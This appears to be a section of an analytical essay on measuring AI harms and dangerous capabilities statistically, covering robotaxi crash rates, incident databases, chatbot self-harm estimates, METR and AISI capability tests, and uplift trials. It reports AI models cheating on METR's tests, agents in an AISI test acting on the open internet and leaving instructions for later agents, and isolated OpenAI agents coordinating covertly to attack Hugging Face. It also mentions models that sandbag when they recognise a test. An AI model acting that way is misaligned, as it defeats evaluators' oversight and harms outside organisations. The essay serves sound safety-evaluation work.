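Human crash rates also differ between cities. Waymo's website gives human benchmarks for serious-injury crashes of 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.15 in Los Angeles and 0.39 in San Francisco. If a fleet moved from San Francisco to Phoenix, its rate of these crashes should fall by about three quarters even if the cars didn't improve. A fair average of the human benchmarks must therefore weight each city by the miles the fleet drives there.

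Critics also question whether the average human driver is the right standard, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace ordinary traffic probably wants the average. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a stricter standard, and someone who could take the train needs a comparison with the train. Streetsblog USA cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. It also notes that crash rates don't count incidents in which robotaxis block emergency vehicles or pass school buses.

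Benchmark error could explain the whole 68% reduction only if the human rate were too high by a factor of about 3.2, and none of these objections seems to imply an error that large. In San Francisco, a factor of about 1.5 would be enough, so the evidence there is much weaker.

Waymo's more recent figures cover more than 220 million miles to March 2026. According to EVwire, the company claims 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes against an expected 48. Allowing only for chance error, the reduction could be between about 82% and 99%. There are still too few miles to tell much about deaths, which are far rarer.

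### What a count of news reports measures

Mengesha and colleagues found 537 federal reports of relevant crashes by automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate. Mengesha and colleagues divided Waymo's miles by its estimated share of the industry, the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars, which is part of what a crash rate is meant to measure. With either share alone, the rate for 2025 would still be lower than the rate for 2024, at about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles.

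For most other AI systems, analysts have no mandatory reports or measure of use comparable to mileage, so they have to start from news reports. Their counts therefore depend on the amount of use and the chance of press coverage as well as on harm per use. If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harms that journalists report rises by a third, the number of news reports doubles.

The two best-known collections of news reports differ in how they define and find incidents. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. 123 named contributors sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents, so a death and the lawsuit that follows it months later can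 count twice. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

A search for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm shows how unreliable such totals can be. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for 2025 in the part of the OECD's monitor they searched, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025 and two for 2024, but a program that estimated the number of harms in each entry put the 2025 total between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that total came from two entries, neither of which described a series of individual injuries. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters on several platforms.

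Someone must also recognise that AI was involved before an event can enter either database. This is easy when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, but much harder when a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

Informal statements about trends can also gain authority as they spread. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post that said deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated likenesses of real people, was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

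Compulsory reporting would help, but the existing rules are narrow. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's had not yet taken effect. The European rules cover certain high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, while the American rules cover only a handful of leading developers. None requires the authorities to publish the reports. Even complete reports would supply only the numerator of an incident rate, which is why IIHS wants national reporting of mileage as well as crashes.

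### Testing the news record against compulsory reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks what happens on the road. They compared 75 incidents from the database, based on 565 news reports from July 2014 to February 2025, with 793 collision reports from the department.

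The paper compares monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025, a period it gives as 85 months, although the dates span 74. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the department recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so either series would explain about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the news series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

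Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", using the level and recent trend of the counts. The aim was to see whether news reports could at least show roughly what stage a hazard had reached. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

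κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 months in which the news database had no incidents. The department received at least one collision report every month, so the two sources could not agree in any of those 46.

Collisions and news reports sometimes moved in opposite directions. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the news database, the average for autonomous vehicles rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavier press coverage. Someone relying only on the news could have concluded that the suspension made the roads more dangerous.

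The California mileage covers December 2020 to November 2024, when the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was essentially flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If the trend were real, it would have lowered the rate by about 1.1 over the period. But its p-value is 0.274, so if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval would also include a rise of about 0.9.

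Abraham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. That is plausible, but they have too little data to establish it. They also compare miles driven only in California with incidents that include some from elsewhere. One of the more serious entries from that period concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, which has little to do with miles driven in Californian tests. Over the full record, the number of incidents rises when the researchers use the date of the incident but falls when they use the date of the report.

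### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues' statistical method failed on news reports alone, so they propose giving the reports to a panel of experts, much as public health agencies use judgement to declare the stage of an epidemic. To illustrate, they read the Californian news reports themselves and, from these alone, identify Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its departure in October 2023. They argue that the last two events match important changes in the compulsory reports, and that a knowledgeable reader can therefore recover much of what the statistics missed.

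The argument has some force, since a specialist would know that Cruise had stopped driving and would not mistake the extra coverage for extra crashes. But Abraham and colleagues reasoned through the case themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already had the compulsory records. Their exercise therefore does not show that independent experts would reach the same answer or agree with each other. A proper test would be to give several panels only the news reports and compare their conclusions with records they had not seen.

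They also assume that a company seeking profit rarely makes its cars more dangerous, and that changes in the number of incidents therefore mostly reflect changes in mileage. A panel that starts from this assumption will have trouble noticing when a software update makes the cars more dangerous. As they acknowledge, the events they identified mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in the danger per mile.

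Deepfakes have no compulsory incident reports to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents and estimated how widely people use deepfake tools from GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects. After adjusting for stars and public attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. The result held when they varied their model's settings, but it relies on stars being a reasonable measure of use. Between February and September 2025, incidents averaged 13.2 a month, the highest level in the data, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had multiplied. They leave open whether the danger had eased or stars had grown faster than actual use.

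### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a denominator for one of the most serious chatbot harms. They asked how many conversations American users have with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
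| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

(The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Dividing 1.7 by 3 gives about 0.57, which differs from 0.56 because of rounding.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating" because harm per conversation fell while the number of conversations grew. They add that total harm can still grow under a mitigating trend, and here the estimate rises by 1.6 million harmful conversations.

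To estimate the number of conversations, they counted 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users as American and scaled this up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include other chatbots. They then multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The user numbers have little effect on the ratio, because doubling them throughout would double both the conversations and the harmful replies. The ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.33 because of the earlier shares of undesired replies, 60%, 20% and 8%, which Mengesha and colleagues derived from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The growth in users only determines how much weight each month gets. The calculation is therefore closer to a projection of one company's test results onto the whole industry than to a measurement of what chatbots told users.

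| Assumption | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Every week, 0.15% of users have such conversations, on every chatbot | The figure describes ChatGPT in 2025, and companion chatbots popular with teenagers may differ |
| Each of these users has one such conversation a week | Some have several, and a long conversation may count twice |
| Real replies are undesired as often as test replies | OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations |
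| The 60% share applies from January 2024 | OpenAI gave no figures for models before GPT-4o, which came out that May |
| Everyone uses the default model | Some users choose another |
| Other chatbots improved when ChatGPT did | Their makers may have changed their models at other times, or not at all |

The assumption about other chatbots looks doubtful, but the ratio falls even without it. If other companies had handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and their chatbots had not improved, the ratio would be about 0.42, still well below 0.60. The assumption about OpenAI's tests matters more. If the company improved its models mainly on conversations like those in the tests, replies to real users may have improved less than replies in the tests. A developer could check this by replaying real conversations through the new model, but an outsider can't.

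Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of 58.6% on "mitigating", 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". To get these weights, they guessed that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then drew thousands of random values within those margins and counted how often harm per conversation fell, reducing the weight when the draws were split between a rise and a fall. The result is sensitive to the guesses. With a factor of 1.5 for harm, the weight on "mitigating" is about 79%, and with a factor of three it is about 39%.

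The simulation also varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm as a share of exposure. An error in the number of users should therefore cancel out of the ratio, but in the simulation it adds uncertainty. But the simulation makes no separate allowance for OpenAI's tests being unrepresentative. The 58.6% reflects the analysts' moderate confidence and is not a measured probability that chatbots became safer.

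### Users, messages and people

OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The same update put the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at about 0.05%. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the same problem could appear in three ways:

| Form | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15%, or about 1 in 670 |
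| Share of messages | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Number of people | About 1.2 million a week |

The share of messages is the smallest figure, even though it includes implicit signs and the share of users does not. One reason is that one qualifying message in a week is enough to count a user, while the rest of that user's messages may be unrelated.

The number of people who have these conversations in a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people have them every week, to about 62 million, if different people have them each week. The weekly figure isn't enough to find the yearly total, which would require following individual users over time.

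These figures measure exposure, not harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without a chatbot, and a good reply may help them. If 8% of these users received an undesired reply, as October's test results would suggest, that would be about 96,000 people a week, or 0.012% of weekly users.

### Attacks that people hide

Dividing harm by exposure works reasonably well for harms that arise in ordinary use, but badly for deliberate attacks, because attackers conceal what they do and choose their targets. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms led to data breaches, and concluded that nobody could tell from public evidence whether the rate was rising or falling.

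The denominator should be all attempted attacks, including those that failed. Firms have little reason to publicise an attack they stopped, and may not have noticed it. In records collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches, meaning successful attacks, made up about 87% of reported incidents at large financial firms in one year and 96% in the next, probably because the failed attacks were never reported to Verizon. The numerator was also unreliable. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size. No source recorded whether the attackers had used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers did.

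Investment scams that use deepfakes raise a similar problem. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and victims can mention AI only if they have recognised the fake. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation, which would make the true number of victims about 20 times the number who complain. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a figure that is easy to find and hardly changes from year to year, but it does not measure how many of them scammers approached.

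Trends in recorded harms can be as misleading as totals, because better AI may change the share of harms that get recorded. If the number of deepfake scams doubles but the fakes become so convincing that victims recognise only half as large a share of them, the recorded number will stay the same. The recorded number could also fall while the harm grows. An analyst could detect this only with evidence that doesn't depend on victims recognising the fake, such as records seized from the scammers.

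## Capability tests on new AI models

Incident records mostly describe harm that has already happened, and a new model has had little time to cause any. Developers and governments therefore test models for dangerous capabilities before harm occurs. In a dangerous-capability test, they choose a task that would be harmful in the real world, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how often the model succeeds at a practice version.

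### Tasks, attempts, scoring and elicitation

A model's measured success rate depends on the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring and how hard testers work to draw out the model's best performance. METR, a research non-profit, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps, and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may produce. METR uses programs and human reviewers to look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescores those runs before calculating the results. The process takes at least a week or two.

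Poor elicitation, such as giving a model weak tools or too little time, makes a capability test miss abilities, much as testing few people in a city misses infections. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits each attempt at its main set of hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The limit lets it compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under this limit. On the sixth, it succeeded every time only after AISI removed the limit, so the limited test had understated its ability.

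A failure therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Even with perfect elicitation, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Toronto's epidemiologists could estimate how many infections they had missed, but testers have much less evidence for estimating how much better a model would have done with better tools or a larger budget.

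The choice of tasks can bias the result upwards. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, so that a program can score them. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing project, and other people judge the result. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A test can therefore underestimate a model's ability on the test's own tasks and still overestimate its ability elsewhere. As with delayed deaths and missed infections, there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

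### Three completions in ten, then six

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on the network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed the attack. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

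In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model and for GPT-5.5. The intervals in the table come from the exact method described earlier.

| Model | Range | Completions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
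| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The model's measured success rate doubled in a month, but if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three completions, in either direction, about 37% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from "Cooling Tower", a range built around the systems that control industrial equipment. The April checkpoint could not complete it, but the later one did within weeks, so the failure was not a lasting limit on Mythos Preview. AISI had warned at the time that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

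One genuine completion shows that a model can carry out such an attack, so the width of the interval hardly matters for that question. The success rate matters more for judging how useful the model would be to an attacker. Even the bottom of the April interval, 7%, is worrying, because someone who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. This was true on AISI's ranges, which had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ten attempts give an imprecise estimate of the success rate on this range,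 and they cannot be used to estimate the rate against a bank.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI capability over time is METR's time horizon. METR collects software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, METR assumes that

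chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take humans, rather than how long the model can work alone.

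METR has revised its estimates repeatedly. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of the same models using a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time after 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

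In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. METR (2026) then examined how other defensible choices would affect the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest at the time. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can find online, about 15% of the set, reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them.

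In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record lowered the estimate because a few failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are also uncertain. About 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best estimate for the task, and where nobody has completed a task, METR uses a researcher's guess. The tasks listed as longest are more likely than others to have overestimated times, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the same part of the method more harshly,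 calling the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers tiny and biased. METR does not claim much precision, and one of the original study's main authors wrote in a January post (METR, 2026) that many people overstate it.

The choice of tasks matters most, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

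Cheating caused an even larger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
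|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Scoring a cheating run as a success is like counting a false positive in an antibody survey, and it distorts the estimate most when there is little real evidence. Scoring it as a failure can also mislead, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve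 the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. With a doubling time of 131 days, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model on the trend by only about four months. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. But most of the alternative choices METR examined lower the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones, so they would also make progress look somewhat slower.

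### How fast hacking ability grows

AISI calculates time horizons for hacking tasks and requires 80% reliability, which makes them much shorter than a lower threshold would. Its figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a 2.5-million-token limit, was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

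Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any single model, since dropping one at a time gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months by AISI's calculation. This supports the estimate somewhat, but less than an independent result would, because software and hacking are related skills and both organisations test many of the same models.

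Like METR, AISI is running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. A perfect score is the zero-event problem in reverse, and it doesn't show how soon success would drop off on longer tasks, so the upper ends of AISI's error bars for the two newest models are very high. Removing the token limit would reduce the underestimate of ability, but it would also push success rates so high that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon. AISI therefore keeps the limit and accepts estimates it knows are too low so that it can still measure a trend.

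### Runs, actions and agents

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system that AISI was using to compare seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken actions on the open internet that were outside the test and directed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they had caused real harm. The test was meant to measure capability, but these figures are about propensity, since nobody had asked the agents to take these actions.

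The 19 actions and 10 runs can support several different rates.

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs with any such action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| The same, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The 8% is an average over an arbitrary mix of models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the average would have been higher without any change in how the models behaved. A developer deciding whether to release Mythos 5 needs that model's own rate, 21%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs and reporting "16% of runs" would be wrong, because several actions came from the same run.

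AISI also stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A confidence interval around the 21% that treated the 43 runs as independent would therefore be too narrow.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem unsolvable by the intended route, though some agents misbehaved without being misled in this way. These conditions probably raised the rates, but nobody knows by how much. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

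The choice of unit matters even more for an attack earlier the same month. During a test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

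Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents is 58%, but the standard 95% interval, about 56% to 61%, is too narrow because it treats the agents as independent. They took part in one coordinated attack, many of them in response to messages from others, so they count as one event, just as 700 people infected at the same wedding count as one outbreak. To estimate how often tests like this one end in an attack on an outside company, the denominator should be the number of such tests. The 1,200 also includes only agents that were already communicating. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 700 would be 3.5% of them.

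### When testing falls behind

A test can only raise the alarm at levels of danger that somebody has built tests for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned this into a mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and let r(u) be the rate at which the available tests detect danger at level u. The estimate of how dangerous a model is equals the highest level that any test has detected. If the model's true level is T, the chance that the tests detect nothing above a lower level y is

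exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

When the detection rate is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(T − y)). The estimate then settles at about 1/k below the true value, so halving the detection rate doubles the underestimate.

In the paper's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold for action is 5. The example compares strong testing with weak testing, which is a quarter as sensitive. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the reported results. If danger rises by one unit per period, strong testing detects the crossing half a period late on average, and weak testing one and a half periods late. The table gives the chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when the model's danger reaches 10.

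| Coverage of the tests | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate at every level | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| The same, with the threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the quality of the tests below level 6 makes no difference, because they provide no information about a threshold at 8. METR's task set has a similar distribution, with many tasks of up to a few hours and five of 16 hours or more.

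Bova and colleagues also recommend starting early and splitting a limited testing budget between dangers close to the current estimate and a distant threshold. Testers who build tests only for the nearby dangers fall further behind over time, because each estimate is too low and they use it to decide where to test next. Testers who prepare only for the distant threshold can't see models approaching it and may be caught unprepared. A late start leaves less time to build tests and less information about where to aim them.

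They expect competition to make matters worse, as companies racing to release products cut testing time. Models that recognise a test and underperform would lower the detection rate at the upper levels, where detection matters most. Even when a test works, a team facing a deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false positive and then spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

The model is better for reasoning about testing than for making predictions. Danger does not really lie on a single scale, and Bova and colleagues explain that detection rates for actual tests are hard to work out. They also assume that tests never produce false positives, so the estimate can only be too low, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour figure shows that this assumption can fail badly.

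### Acting on "cannot rule out"

If tests give only lower bounds on a model's capabilities, a company that waits for proof of danger will usually act late. OpenAI did not wait for proof with GPT-6 Astra. The top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached this level for hacking. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

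Immediately after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its safety testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

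OpenAI made the designation firm on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, in *Path to Astra* (2026). After further tests, the company believed that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step direction. Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features.

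The case for acting on 7 August rests partly on how the cost of precautions compares with the loss they could prevent. If precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of L should the model prove dangerous, they are worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above C/L. If the loss is 20 times the cost of delay, the threshold is 5%. Lipsitch made the same kind of argument for acting early against COVID-19. Waiting until release would not have been safe either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. A rule that takes effect when danger can't be excluded also makes it harder for a hurried team to explain away its first bad result.

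The "cannot rule out" condition may be too easy to meet. If current tests can rarely exclude a dangerous capability, as the *Singapore Consensus* holds, a cautious company could say the same of almost any strong model, and the label would carry little information. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this problem is real, but that evaluators are sometimes willing to conclude that a model falls below a threshold. Although its main measurement had failed, METR concluded from other evidence that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, a separate category in the same framework. That conclusion was a judgement and could be wrong.

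Delay also has drawbacks for people outside the company. AISI notes that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding software flaws, so holding back a strong model can leave some flaws unfixed for longer. These drawbacks are hard to compare with the danger OpenAI warned of in August, because it gave no probability.

The September designation also does not prove that the policy works. OpenAI made both assessments of its own model, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Even if the second is correct, one justified alarm out of one is very little evidence of how often such alarms would be justified. The exact method gives a lower 95% limit of 5% for that rate.

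The decision in August still looks sound, mainly because it was easy to reverse. OpenAI could have resumed the paused work within days if later tests had been reassuring, but nobody can undo a model's effects once attackers have used it. The argument would be weaker for a restriction that lasted a year or kept the model from defenders altogether. Such decisions would also be easier to check if companies made commitments beforehand. For periods when danger is rising slowly and is not yet near any threshold, Bova and colleagues propose registering new tests in advance, along with the results to expect if current estimates are accurate and those to expect if they are biased. A company that issues a warning could similarly state which result would lead it to withdraw the warning.

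## Controlled trials of what AI adds to a person's ability

Tests like AISI's and METR's measure what a model can do, but the danger it adds also depends on what people could already do without it. If a chatbot gives correct instructions for a harmful task in 90% of tests, but anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine, the chatbot has added very little. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much access to an AI system increases a person's success at a task.

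Researchers measure uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability, with controlled trials. They randomly assign some volunteers to use the system and the rest to a comparison group, which usually has only the ordinary internet, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more or less skilled than people who don't.

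### Differences, ratios and power

Suppose that 10 of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it with the internet and a chatbot. The risk difference is 15% − 10%, or 5 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 15%/10%, or 1.5. Statisticians say "risk" even when the outcome is a success. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure in each group. Here it is (15/85)/(10/90), or about 1.6. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but further from 1 than the risk ratio when success is common.

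A risk ratio can sound alarming even when hardly anyone succeeds with or without AI. An increase from one in a million to three in a million is a risk ratio of 3 but a risk difference of only two in a million. Estimating the number of attacks from either figure would also require an estimate of how many people would try, which no trial provides.

The primary endpoint is the outcome that researchers choose in advance as the main test. Without one, they could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever looked most striking. Even if the AI system had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent outcomes was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

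Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. A trial with low power will often miss a real effect.

### Two studies from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND report, describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. After seven weeks, experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

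Teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, 0.22 points lower than teams without one (p = 0.64). An approximate 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published scores, runs from −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the chatbots could have given a modest benefit. Individual teams differed by far more than the two group averages did. Two extra teams used the same chatbot on the same scenario, and one scored 5.24 while the other scored 1.25. The higher-scoring team was expert at bypassing chatbot safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading of published research.

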